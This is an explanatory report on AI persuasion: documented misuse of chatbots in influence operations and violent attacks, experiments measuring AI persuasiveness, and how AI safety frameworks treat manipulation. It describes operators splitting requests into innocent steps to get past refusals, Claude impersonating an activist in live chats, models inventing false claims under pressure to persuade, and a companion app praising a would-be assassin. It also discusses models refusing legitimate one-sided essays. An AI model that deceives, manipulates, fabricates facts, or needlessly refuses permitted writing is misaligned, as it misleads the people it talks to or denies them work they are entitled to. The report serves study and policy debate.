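In July 2026 Anthropic still judged the unrestricted Claude Opus 5 to be well below the level needed for an autonomous operation, but the gap narrowed quickly. By September, the unrestricted Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 out of 32 on voter suppression and 28.5 on polarisation, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. The test had been revised, so these scores aren't comparable with the April percentages. The simulated campaigns lasted several weeks, and the model had to cope with account bans and posting limits.

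Anthropic called the September result inconclusive because the model scored too close to the maximum for the test to separate levels of ability, and because Claude simulated the targets. A simulated voter may be easier or harder to fool than a real one, and the test can't measure whether a real person would trust the model or keep a new belief afterwards. The result still gives developers a strong reason to keep models from operating fake accounts on their own, but much less reason to stop a person from getting one essay.

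The refusals came in two scenarios that openly asked for things Anthropic forbids. A careful operator would instead split the work into innocent-looking steps. In separate simulated conversations that imitated such tactics, Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90 percent of the time and Opus 4.7 did so 94 percent of the time. Those are good scores for a single conversation, but an operator who can open new accounts can try many times.

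### Radicalisation

Radicalisation is harder to separate from moral argument. John Brown led an armed raid on Harpers Ferry in 1859, hoping to start a slave revolt. To defend him as strongly as possible, a writer has to argue that his violence was justified, and people have made that case in classrooms ever since. A recruiter could use much of the same reasoning, but the recruiter also names a group that exists now and tells the reader to join it. A developer can therefore have a model refuse to write that call to act without also refusing to write an essay defending Brown.

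Extremists have used generative AI. Supporters of Islamic State circulated news bulletins with AI-generated presenters in 2024, and Europol, the European Union's police agency, warned in 2025 that terrorists and violent extremists were using the technology to make propaganda. Counting such material is much easier than showing that it won over anyone whom older propaganda would have missed, because recruits usually also have friends, forums and grievances pushing them toward extremism.

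The companies' reports add little direct evidence about recruitment. The seven areas of misuse in Anthropic's September report include influence operations, scams and conventional weapons, but not extremist recruitment. Anthropic selected cases that were notable and novel, so recruiters may be using Claude without appearing in the report. OpenAI found that some accounts in the campaign for the alleged Russian cult leader Konstantin Rudnev asked for cold-outreach messages to promote women's groups. Some of the material mentioned yoga, shamanism and meditation, which press reports describe as ways of recruiting for the alleged cult. OpenAI couldn't confirm what the messages were for.

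In a more worrying case, Anthropic linked an operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition group, and its political wing. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know that an AI was involved. They also collected data from more than 500 channels to sort people inside Iran by details such as age, occupation, politics and arrest history. A message from a trusted friend is likely to be more persuasive than a pamphlet from a stranger. But Anthropic reported no evidence that the conversations changed anyone's mind, and the clearest wrong in them was that the operators impersonated the activist.

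Several violent attackers consulted chatbots beforehand. In January 2025, a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, and police said he had used ChatGPT to look up information about explosives. Federal prosecutors said the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs that May had also used an AI chat program to research explosives. A restriction on persuasive writing would not have stopped either man, because both were asking for technical information.

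The Palm Springs case also shows why banning positions would be a poor way to prevent violence. The bomber held an extreme form of antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to bring people into existence. Philosophers such as David Benatar have defended antinatalism in academic books without endorsing violence, and a seminar on the ethics of having children could hardly leave it out. If a model refused to argue for antinatalism because one believer built a bomb, the seminar would lose the model's help with a serious position, while a future attacker could still read about it in a library.

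The clearest example of a chatbot encouraging an attack dates from 2021. On Christmas Day that year, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion on the Replika app, and when he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. Chail was psychotic at the time, so it is difficult to say how much the replies influenced him. The companion expressed approval of what he told it but offered little argument for killing anyone, so he needed a safeguard that stopped it from expressing approval.

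OpenAI faced a different problem in Canada. In June 2025 it banned a user over violent messages and decided not to tell the police. In February 2026 the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The company had noticed warning signs, but the ban doesn't show that ChatGPT persuaded the user of anything. Cases like this mainly raise the question of when a company should alert someone.

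The documented harms of chatbots in this area are mostly technical help, encouragement and missed warnings. It is reasonable to fear that AI-written arguments will recruit people, since human-written ones have done so for centuries, but the evidence that they do is so far weak.

### Where a banned propagandist goes

Critics argue that the restrictions mostly shift misuse to other models. A propagandist whose request ChatGPT refuses can switch to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone can run it privately and remove its safeguards. But a school or a citizens' assembly will probably keep using a mainstream service and accept its refusals.

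One case in OpenAI's February report follows this pattern closely. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. The plan included fake complaints from foreign residents and accusations of far-right sympathies. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's other reports mentioned experiments with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, but OpenAI couldn't verify them.

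CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, also seems to have made the switch. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (Recorded Future, 2025) presents evidence that the network runs its own uncensored models based on Meta's Llama 3. Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence company, identified two versions that CopyCop was probably using, both built on a small model with eight billion parameters. The company found only marginal improvements in the network's reach and credibility.

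Defenders of the restrictions reply that an operator who leaves a mainstream service has to set up and maintain a model, and perhaps accept worse writing. This should deter amateurs but is unlikely to deter professionals much. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement claimed that 300 people in one province were working on influence operations. Rybar's most ambitious proposal for a campaign in Africa had an annual budget of up to $600,000, and running a small model would cost a tiny fraction of that. Worse writing may not matter much either, if the number of followers determines who sees a post.

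A better reply is that companies can detect operators who use mainstream services, because those operators leave records. The user who asked about Takaichi gave OpenAI a detailed view of a much larger operation by pasting in status reports. The reports described over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts had drawn over 300 shares or comments. OpenAI's investigation of the Burke Institute began with AI-generated posts and led to the fake institution behind them. Companies can also follow an operator from one service to another. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI passed on a tip about banned users returning to its platform.

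But a company can detect misuse without refusing requests. It learns more from a propagandist who stays than from one who moves to a private model after a refusal, though it can't knowingly keep writing fake news to gather intelligence. It can let ordinary arguments through, watch for signs of coordination, such as one person running 29 accounts, and ban the accounts it finds. Social media platforms can also act once the posts appear. The user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the anti-Takaichi accounts within days, and the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had at most four views each.

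How much the displacement argument matters depends on what a developer refuses. A citizens' assembly has no use for invented journalists or a thousand fake accounts, so refusing to supply them is worthwhile even if it hinders propagandists only slightly. But if a model refuses to argue one side of the question before the assembly, its members may never hear that side argued well, whereas the anti-Takaichi campaign was under way about two weeks after ChatGPT refused to help plan it.

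## How far can AI-written arguments change people's minds?

In experiments, talking with a recent AI model for about ten minutes moves people's agreement with a political statement roughly 9 to 14 points on a 100-point scale, towards the position the model was arguing for. Most of that change fades within months. Factual claims, true or false, seem to account for much of the effect, while fitting the message to the individual adds little. Researchers have studied moral views much less than policy preferences.

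### How a persuasion experiment works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can persuade people that the law should permit euthanasia. They recruit 200 people and ask each to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they agree that it should. They then randomly assign 100 people to talk with the chatbot while it argues for legalisation. The other 100, the control group, talk with it about travel. Afterwards, everyone rates their agreement again.

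Suppose both groups start at an average of 50, and the persuasion group ends at 62 and the control group at 52. The effect is the difference between the final averages, 10 percentage points. The persuasion group rose by 12, but the control group rose by 2 without hearing any argument, so the researchers can't attribute all 12 points to the chatbot. Because random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, the argument is the most likely cause of the other 10. With only 100 people in each group, chance could still account for several points, so the better studies recruit thousands.

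An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone shifted slightly, or that 20 people out of 100 shifted by 50 points and the other 80 didn't change. Some researchers therefore count how many people end up supporting the policy. They also ask the same question again later to measure whether the effect persists. If the groups averaged 56 and 52 after a month, 4 of the original 10 points would remain.

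### Campaign adverts and champion debaters

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used this design with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved participants by an average of 9.4 points. Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message, which moved them by about 7 points. A conversation with the same model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than the message. A single essay is closer to the message than to the conversation, so most figures in this field probably overstate what one essay would do. Written messages can still shift opinion on divisive subjects. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found such shifts on several policies, including a ban on assault weapons.

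Preferences between well-known candidates moved less. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned 2,306 citizens to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* About six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, put that at roughly four times the average effect of the political adverts tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

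In direct comparisons, newer models have also persuaded more people than campaign material. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Chen, Kalla and Le tested seven models on 19,145 people. Chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for in-state college tuition by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The comparison somewhat favours the chatbots, because the video lasted a minute at most and couldn't answer objections. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), found no significant difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human videos.

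A fairer test compares the model with a person in the same kind of text chat. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's views by 8.3 points. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in some of the studies, averaged 13.9 points across the first two studies. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various groups of humans.

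The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than champion debaters who had practised against it, though matching them is still impressive. Someone reading an essay at her own pace can stop to look things up, and she doesn't face the rapid stream of replies that gave the AI its lead.

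### What makes a model more persuasive

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues varied several features separately, which makes it possible to compare them.

| Feature | What the researchers compared | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| Developer's later training | Two releases of GPT-4o of about the same size | 3.5 |
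| Training for persuasion, open models | Choosing the most promising of at least 12 draft replies | 2.3 |
| Training for persuasion, commercial models | The same method | 0.6 |
| Prompt | "Use facts and evidence" against "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | Information about the user against none | 0.4 |

To make a model more persuasive, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to recognize which replies changed people's minds, then had it choose each reply. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, matching a commercial version of GPT-4o from the previous summer. Anyone with modest equipment could do the same, so a propagandist who switches to an open model may not lose much persuasiveness.

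Most features that raised persuasion also raised the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Prompts that told the model to reframe the issue in the listener's moral terms, or to draw out the listener's own experience, did worse than a plain instruction to persuade. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions*, reports that when Lin and colleagues stopped the chatbot from using facts, its effect fell by more than half.

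Chen and colleagues found that telling a model to argue from information does not always make it more persuasive. The instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. In their conversations, attitude change was strongly linked to urging people to do something, but had no clear link to citing sources and numbers. Hedging was linked to smaller changes, which fits the worry about weakened compliance. But this is only a correlation, and a chatbot may hedge more when someone is already resisting.

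The chatbots in these experiments almost always argued the side that Chen and colleagues gave them, though in one conversation Claude declined to persuade and discussed both sides instead. The results therefore come from mainstream policies that models readily defend, and they are a poor guide to how persuasive a model would be on positions it usually refuses to argue.

### Does targeting add much?

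The best-known evidence for targeting has weakened. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. With those details, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81 percent compared with a human opponent who lacked them. The paper also reported that GPT-4 was more persuasive with the details than without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that conclusion in *Author Correction* (September 2026) because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate still favours personalisation, but the plausible range runs from a slight disadvantage to more than double the odds.

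Larger studies point to a small effect. The 0.4-point figure in the table combines results from several methods, including one that trained models on people's stated views and nine items of personal information. No method added more than a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that neither microtargeted nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

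None of these experiments gave the model what the letter-writer knows about his bereaved neighbour. Age and party membership are crude guides to a person, and a model that knew about her husband's last weeks might be more persuasive. The letter would also come from a friend. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their persuaders were all strangers to the people they talked to, and that existing relationships can make messages unusually effective. The evidence therefore gives reason to doubt that demographic targeting makes AI arguments much more powerful, but it doesn't show how well a message built around someone's private grief would work.

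### More persuasive, less accurate

About 81 percent of the claims in the 2025 experiments were accurate, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o got 62 percent of its claims right when the prompt told it to rely on facts and evidence, compared with 78 percent under other prompts. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, nearly 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), David Rand, who worked on both this study and the one on voters, suspects that a chatbot pushed to make more and more claims eventually runs out of true ones and starts to invent them.

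The false claims seem to have been a by-product of the pressure to persuade, because making more of them didn't help. When the researchers told one Llama model to use fabricated information, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. More worryingly, in the contest with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and that a persuader's actual error rate had almost no connection with whether people felt lied to. An advocate therefore loses nothing in the short run by making false claims.

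*Tailored Truths* (2025), a smaller experiment, is a partial exception. A model that personalised its arguments was less persuasive than a plain debater, but one that combined personalisation with made-up statistics was more persuasive. If that result holds up, personalisation may matter most when it is combined with fabrication.

This evidence supports a rule against falsehood more strongly than a rule against targeting. Removing false claims would correct a documented fault and should make honest advocates only slightly less persuasive, while a ban on demographic tailoring would remove an effect that most studies find small. But models produced many of the falsehoods in these experiments without being asked to lie. A usage policy that forbids customers to deceive would not prevent these, so developers would have to train models to argue accurately. The debater experiments suggest this is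 possible, because some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate.

In a commentary on the voter study, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that gaps in models' knowledge can spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when the models are instructed to be truthful. This matters for open debate because one of two equally fluent essays on euthanasia could leave a committee worse informed than the other.

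### Changing a mind and getting someone to act

A recruiter wants people to act, and the methods that best change opinions may not be the best at producing action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models urge 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom to sign real petitions on issues such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the models and methods that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that most increased signatures.

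The instruction to provide information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but was the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies, including emotional appeals, making concrete plans and asking for small commitments first, raised signing by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who already supported it.

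This gives developers some empirical reason to treat calls to action differently from essays. But signing a petition is very different from joining a violent group, so these numbers are not a sound basis for estimating a recruitment rate.

### Moral views

Few experiments measure moral views, and those that do are small. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two versions of GPT-4o, one to argue from moral rules that hold whatever the consequences (deontology) and the other to argue for the greatest overall well-being (utilitarianism). In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, discussed them with one version a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

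People's judgements moved towards the principles of the version of the chatbot they had talked to. Immediately afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their leaning towards rules and 0.98 in their leaning towards overall well-being, which are large gaps by the usual conventions. Two weeks later, the gaps had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73. The researchers take the remaining gaps as a sign that people had absorbed the reasoning. But the participants faced the same 20 dilemmas each time, and some may simply have remembered the answers they reached with the chatbot. In a second experiment, the shifts also affected how people evaluated social policies.

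Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate wrongs such as a manager's promotion of an underperforming relative. The chatbot argued for leniency when a participant rated a case above the middle of the nine-point scale, and for severity when the rating was below it. Low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average, while high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and the changes persisted two weeks later. The participants didn't know that the chatbot was trying to influence them, and they found it no more convincing than a neutral one.

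Extreme ratings tend to drift back towards the middle when people give them a second time, and the chatbot always argued in that direction, so this drift could look like persuasion. Teng and colleagues report checks that ruled this out. Their control cases are little help, though, because the average rating there started near the middle and would not be expected to drift.

The evidence on factual beliefs is firmer. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that personalised conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 21 percent, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. Moral disagreements are often partly factual. Someone who opposes legal euthanasia because she fears that families will put pressure on elderly relatives could change her mind after seeing figures from countries that allow it. If she instead thinks that killing an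 innocent person is always wrong, the figures don't address her objection, and a model whose strength is supplying many claims may be much less persuasive. The two moral studies don't settle whether this is so, because neither compared a factual case with a purely moral one.

### Outside the experiment

Most participants in the large experiments were paid, so the persuader had their attention for several minutes. In the contest with debaters, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long without pay, whether or not AI writing is restricted. Real influence operations also had difficulty getting attention, and the size of an account's following seemed to matter more than the wording of its posts.

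Participants in the two large studies of 2025 also knew that they were talking to an AI, and in the voter study they knew it would try to persuade them. An AI that hid its identity or its aim might persuade more or less. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a chatbot trying to correct misconceptions about economics was less persuasive when it had a reputation for partisan bias. A model known for refusing to write one side's arguments could lose that side's trust on other subjects too.

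Most follow-up periods have been short. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect they measured persisted. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people who had talked to an AI or a human persuader five to ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A lasting shift of two points could decide a close referendum if most voters had such a conversation, but a rival campaign would be talking to the same voters.

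### When people hear both sides

Most of these experiments lack that kind of competition, since people hear one advocate and have only their own objections to set against it. The few studies that supply an opposing case suggest more moderate changes. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people who argued for their own view against an AI softened their position and thought better of their opponents. Their opinions became less polarised by 0.43 standard deviations compared with those of people who wrote an essay alone. When people instead argued against their own view, the AI defended what they really believed, which seems to have discouraged them from reconsidering.

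In one experiment, six people watched AI-generated rap battles in Japanese on 20 questions, such as whether to charge for ambulances. *Supporting Perspective Acquisition and Opinion Formation on Societal Issues* (2026) reports that stances changed in 63 of 120 cases, usually by one step or towards a weaker view, and that complete reversals were rare. With six viewers and no control group, the study can't show how much of the change came from hearing both sides.

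In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people who debated a chatbot barely changed their opinions, while the chatbot's position moved towards theirs. A chatbot that does this is less useful to someone who wants a firm opponent to test a moral belief. Debates between two AI advocates avoid that problem if each keeps to its side. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people who judged such debates corrected some of their mistakes, but moral questions such as euthanasia have no agreed answer to check judgments against.

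Older research suggests that the quality of each case matters more when people see both sides. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) recounts a 2007 finding by the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman that strong ways of presenting an issue dominated weak ones when people saw both, but not when they saw only one. A weak essay for euthanasia might therefore sway a committee that read nothing else, but do badly if the committee also read a strong essay against it. Hackenburg and colleagues see a source of power for developers, because even if both sides can use the best models, the companies that build them could favor one side by choosing which positions the models will argue for.

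## Do AI safety frameworks treat persuasion as a dangerous capability?

AI companies disagree about this. OpenAI put persuasion on its list of potentially catastrophic capabilities in 2023 and removed it in April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a narrower category, harmful manipulation, to its list, and in December 2025 Anthropic included that category in a framework written to comply with regulation. Google's threshold doesn't require a model to refuse to write an openly one-sided essay. OpenAI's original category, however, could have pushed the company towards making its models write such essays less persuasively.

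### What it means to track a capability

A safety framework is a company's published plan for models that might cause severe harm. Unlike a usage policy, which deals with what customers do, it deals with what a model could do for them without safeguards. To track a capability, a company needs a threat model (an account of how the harm would happen), a threshold (the level of ability at which the harm becomes a serious possibility), an evaluation (a test of whether a model has reached that level), and safeguards that apply once it has.

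OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how these parts fit together for biological weapons. The threat model is a terrorist with only basic training who uses a model to create a known biological threat. A model reaches the threshold if it helps such a person meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI tests for this with questions about five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to the release. It uses a version of the model that rarely refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could extract. If the model reaches the threshold, OpenAI must put adequate safeguards in place before releasing it, such as trained refusals, monitoring, or limiting access to people it trusts.

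Persuasion is harder to fit into this scheme. Few people have a good reason to ask how to release a pathogen, but teachers, lawyers and clergy persuade people for a living, and a useful writing assistant has to be persuasive to some degree. A threshold therefore has to specify how much persuasion is too much, or which kind is dangerous. OpenAI tried to specify the amount in its first framework, and Google tries to specify the kind in its own.

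### OpenAI's four levels

In the first version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The category covered fixed text as well as conversation. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes people a lot of work, while a model could produce persuasive content up to its own level of ability at almost no cost. It therefore rated models by the level of human persuasion they could match.

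| Level | What the model can match or do | OpenAI's concern |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Negligible, since such articles are everywhere |
| Medium | A typical op-ed, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Something like a large, cheap workforce for biased journalism, voter drives and scams |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | Persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Control of states, theft of secrets, interference with democracy |

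OpenAI could release a model only if it rated Medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it rated High or lower. The company called its estimates of these levels speculative.

The models that beat champion debaters in 2026 were clearly more persuasive than a randomly chosen person. It is impossible to tell whether they would have rated High, because OpenAI didn't specify how many people a country-wide change agent persuades, or by how much. Someone who changes a whole country usually has a reputation and a following as well as good arguments, but a test of ten-minute conversations measures only the arguments.

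The levels also did not distinguish fair from unfair persuasion. A model could have reached High by writing accurate, well-reasoned essays, and OpenAI would then have had to lower the model's rating before release. It could have done so by monitoring accounts, refusing certain requests, or making the model argue less well. The last option would have given a group deliberating about euthanasia weaker essays on both sides.

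### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has set five tests for tracking a capability. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it removed persuasion because the risks don't fit these criteria and many of them need society-wide solutions, such as laws and technical standards for showing where AI content came from. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it will instead handle persuasion risks through limits on campaigning and lobbying, investigations of misuse, and the Model Spec, which prohibits targeted political manipulation.

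OpenAI doesn't discuss each test separately, but two of them look hard for persuasion to meet. A stolen election is a grave harm, but it may kill nobody and has no obvious dollar value. Changes of opinion also tend to fade within months, though an election result stands even after voters change their minds back.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objects most strongly to the last test. He accepts that a harm people can deal with after it starts may not belong in such a framework, and that society has to handle many aspects of persuasion. But people usually don't want their beliefs undone, so successful persuasion could remove the motive for a remedy. A model at the Critical level could presumably also convince people that it wasn't. He argues that society could not cope with such a model, and that a company should track dangers long before they arrive.

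Other critics worried about the timing of the change and whom it might harm. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who called the change a mistake "given the increasing persuasive power of LLMs". Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, said persuasion may be far more dangerous for children, for people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be a troubling trend if companies gave risks lower priority just as their systems came closer to posing them.

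An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously to Goldman and Kahn, defended the decision. He thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through the terms of service, because developers find this risk hard to test for before release. The risk is also vaguer than the risk from weapons, and persuasion has a greater mix of benefit and harm. The ability to change minds that helps a propagandist has also helped people give up conspiracy theories.

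This defence works well for the misuse that companies have documented. The French agency with 70 fake news sites broke rules about false identities, and Anthropic could establish that only by looking at what the agency did with its articles. Testing Claude's persuasiveness before release would not have revealed this. But terms of service would be little use against the model Mowshowitz fears, since the harm would begin as soon as people talked to it.

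No experiment so far comes close to showing such a model, so OpenAI's decision not to track persuasion fully is defensible. Dropping the subject from the framework altogether is harder to defend. OpenAI keeps a second list, called Research Categories, for capabilities that might one day cause severe harm but don't yet meet all five tests. That list includes nuclear weapons, although OpenAI concedes that nobody can fully study the risk outside classified settings. Persuasion is much easier to study, and OpenAI doesn't discuss listing it there in its explanation.

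### Google's narrower threshold

In September 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a Google DeepMind Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. Google uses this term for a capability threshold at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, keeps the level with almost identical wording. A model reaches it if its manipulative abilities let it "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings that Google has identified. The change must happen "over the course of interactions with the model", and it must be reasonable to expect extra harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI.

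These conditions exclude many cases, such as a model that talks one gullible user into a bad investment or one that shifts opinions without affecting what anyone does. The interaction requirement matters most for influence operations. People who read a thousand posts from invented accounts never talk to the model that wrote them, so such a campaign probably falls outside the threshold however many people it fools. The operation in which Claude posed as an Iranian activist and chatted with his contacts is much closer to what Google describes, although there is no sign that it reached a severe scale.

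Google also sets alert thresholds to identify models that may soon reach the level. When a model hits one, Google assesses it more closely and prepares a response plan. If a model reaches the level, Google may release it only after preparing a safety case, a documented argument that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. The safeguards can include further training, monitoring, action against accounts and identity checks. Google may also consider whether a rival model with the same ability and weaker safeguards is already publicly available, in which case releasing its own would add little risk.

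Like OpenAI, Google thinks society can partly defend itself against persuasion, but it keeps manipulation in its framework. It cites the slower pace of the harm as a reason not to require very costly protection against theft of the model. Google calls the level exploratory and expects that it may change substantially. Version 3.1 added lower thresholds, meant to catch less extreme harms, for weapons and for risks from misaligned models and automated AI research, but not for manipulation. Manipulation that causes less than severe harm is therefore still left to Google's ordinary policies.

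### Testing manipulation on ten thousand people

Google can't tell from a model's text alone whether manipulation would succeed, because success depends on how a person responds. Akbulut and colleagues therefore gave 10,101 participants choices about public policy, money or health in nine studies published in March 2026. The financial studies used simulated investments, and the health studies concerned dietary supplements.

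Each participant first rated a belief from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, while a control group read information cards. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal of promoting one option. With some participants, they also told it to use particular manipulative tactics. With others, they didn't tell it to manipulate, and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive. Afterwards participants rated the belief again and decided whether to act on it, once by committing in principle and once by committing money.

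Akbulut and colleagues measured efficacy and propensity separately. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or actions changed compared with the control group. Propensity is how often the model used manipulative tactics, whether or not they worked. A model that flatters and threatens in every message could have high propensity but no efficacy, and a more skilled model might need very few manipulative tactics. King (2026) reports in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Gemini used the most manipulative tactics when instructed to use them. It was least effective on health, and success in one domain didn't predict success in another.

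The efficacy measure counts every change of mind, including those made for good reasons. The researchers acknowledge this by calling it "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy. Their control group shows how much conversation adds to reading, but it can't separate tricks from sound arguments. A model that persuaded people with relevant facts could score as high as one that frightened them. Google's threshold also requires severe harm, which should exclude honest arguments, but researchers can't ethically cause severe harm to test whether a model is capable of it. Someone therefore has to judge what a changed preference about supplements implies about more serious decisions.

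Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found the model more effective at manipulation than the non-AI baseline, but not significantly more so than earlier models. The model stayed below the alert threshold for manipulation but reached the one for cyberattacks. In October 2026, Google assessed a newer model against the manipulation level, and outside testers also examined it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes separate tests of the safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons but none for manipulation, which suggests the model did not reach that level.

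This work partly answers the objection that developers can't test for manipulation before release. Google has made its materials public, so other companies could run the same studies. But a developer that releases a model every few months would need thousands of new participants each time, and the results differed between countries and topics. King also warns that behaviour in a controlled study doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Google hasn't yet found an ethical way to test manipulation of deeply held personal beliefs, which would include many moral beliefs.

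### Anthropic and the European rules

Anthropic has two safety frameworks, and only one covers manipulation. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary and sets out what the company considers best practice. According to Anthropic, the policy's thresholds as of July 2026 covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, adds harmful manipulation, cyberattacks and other risks. Anthropic uses it to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and with other regulation. The company therefore assesses manipulation, but leaving it out of the voluntary policy suggests that Anthropic doesn't consider it as serious a danger as biological weapons.

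xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation alongside weapons and cyberattacks. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes persuasion and manipulation among seven areas of critical risk.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans harmful manipulation, including subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. The ban applies to what someone does with an AI system, however capable the model is. The EU also addresses manipulation through a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. The code works more like a company's framework, because developers that sign it agree to assess large-scale risks and keep them acceptable.

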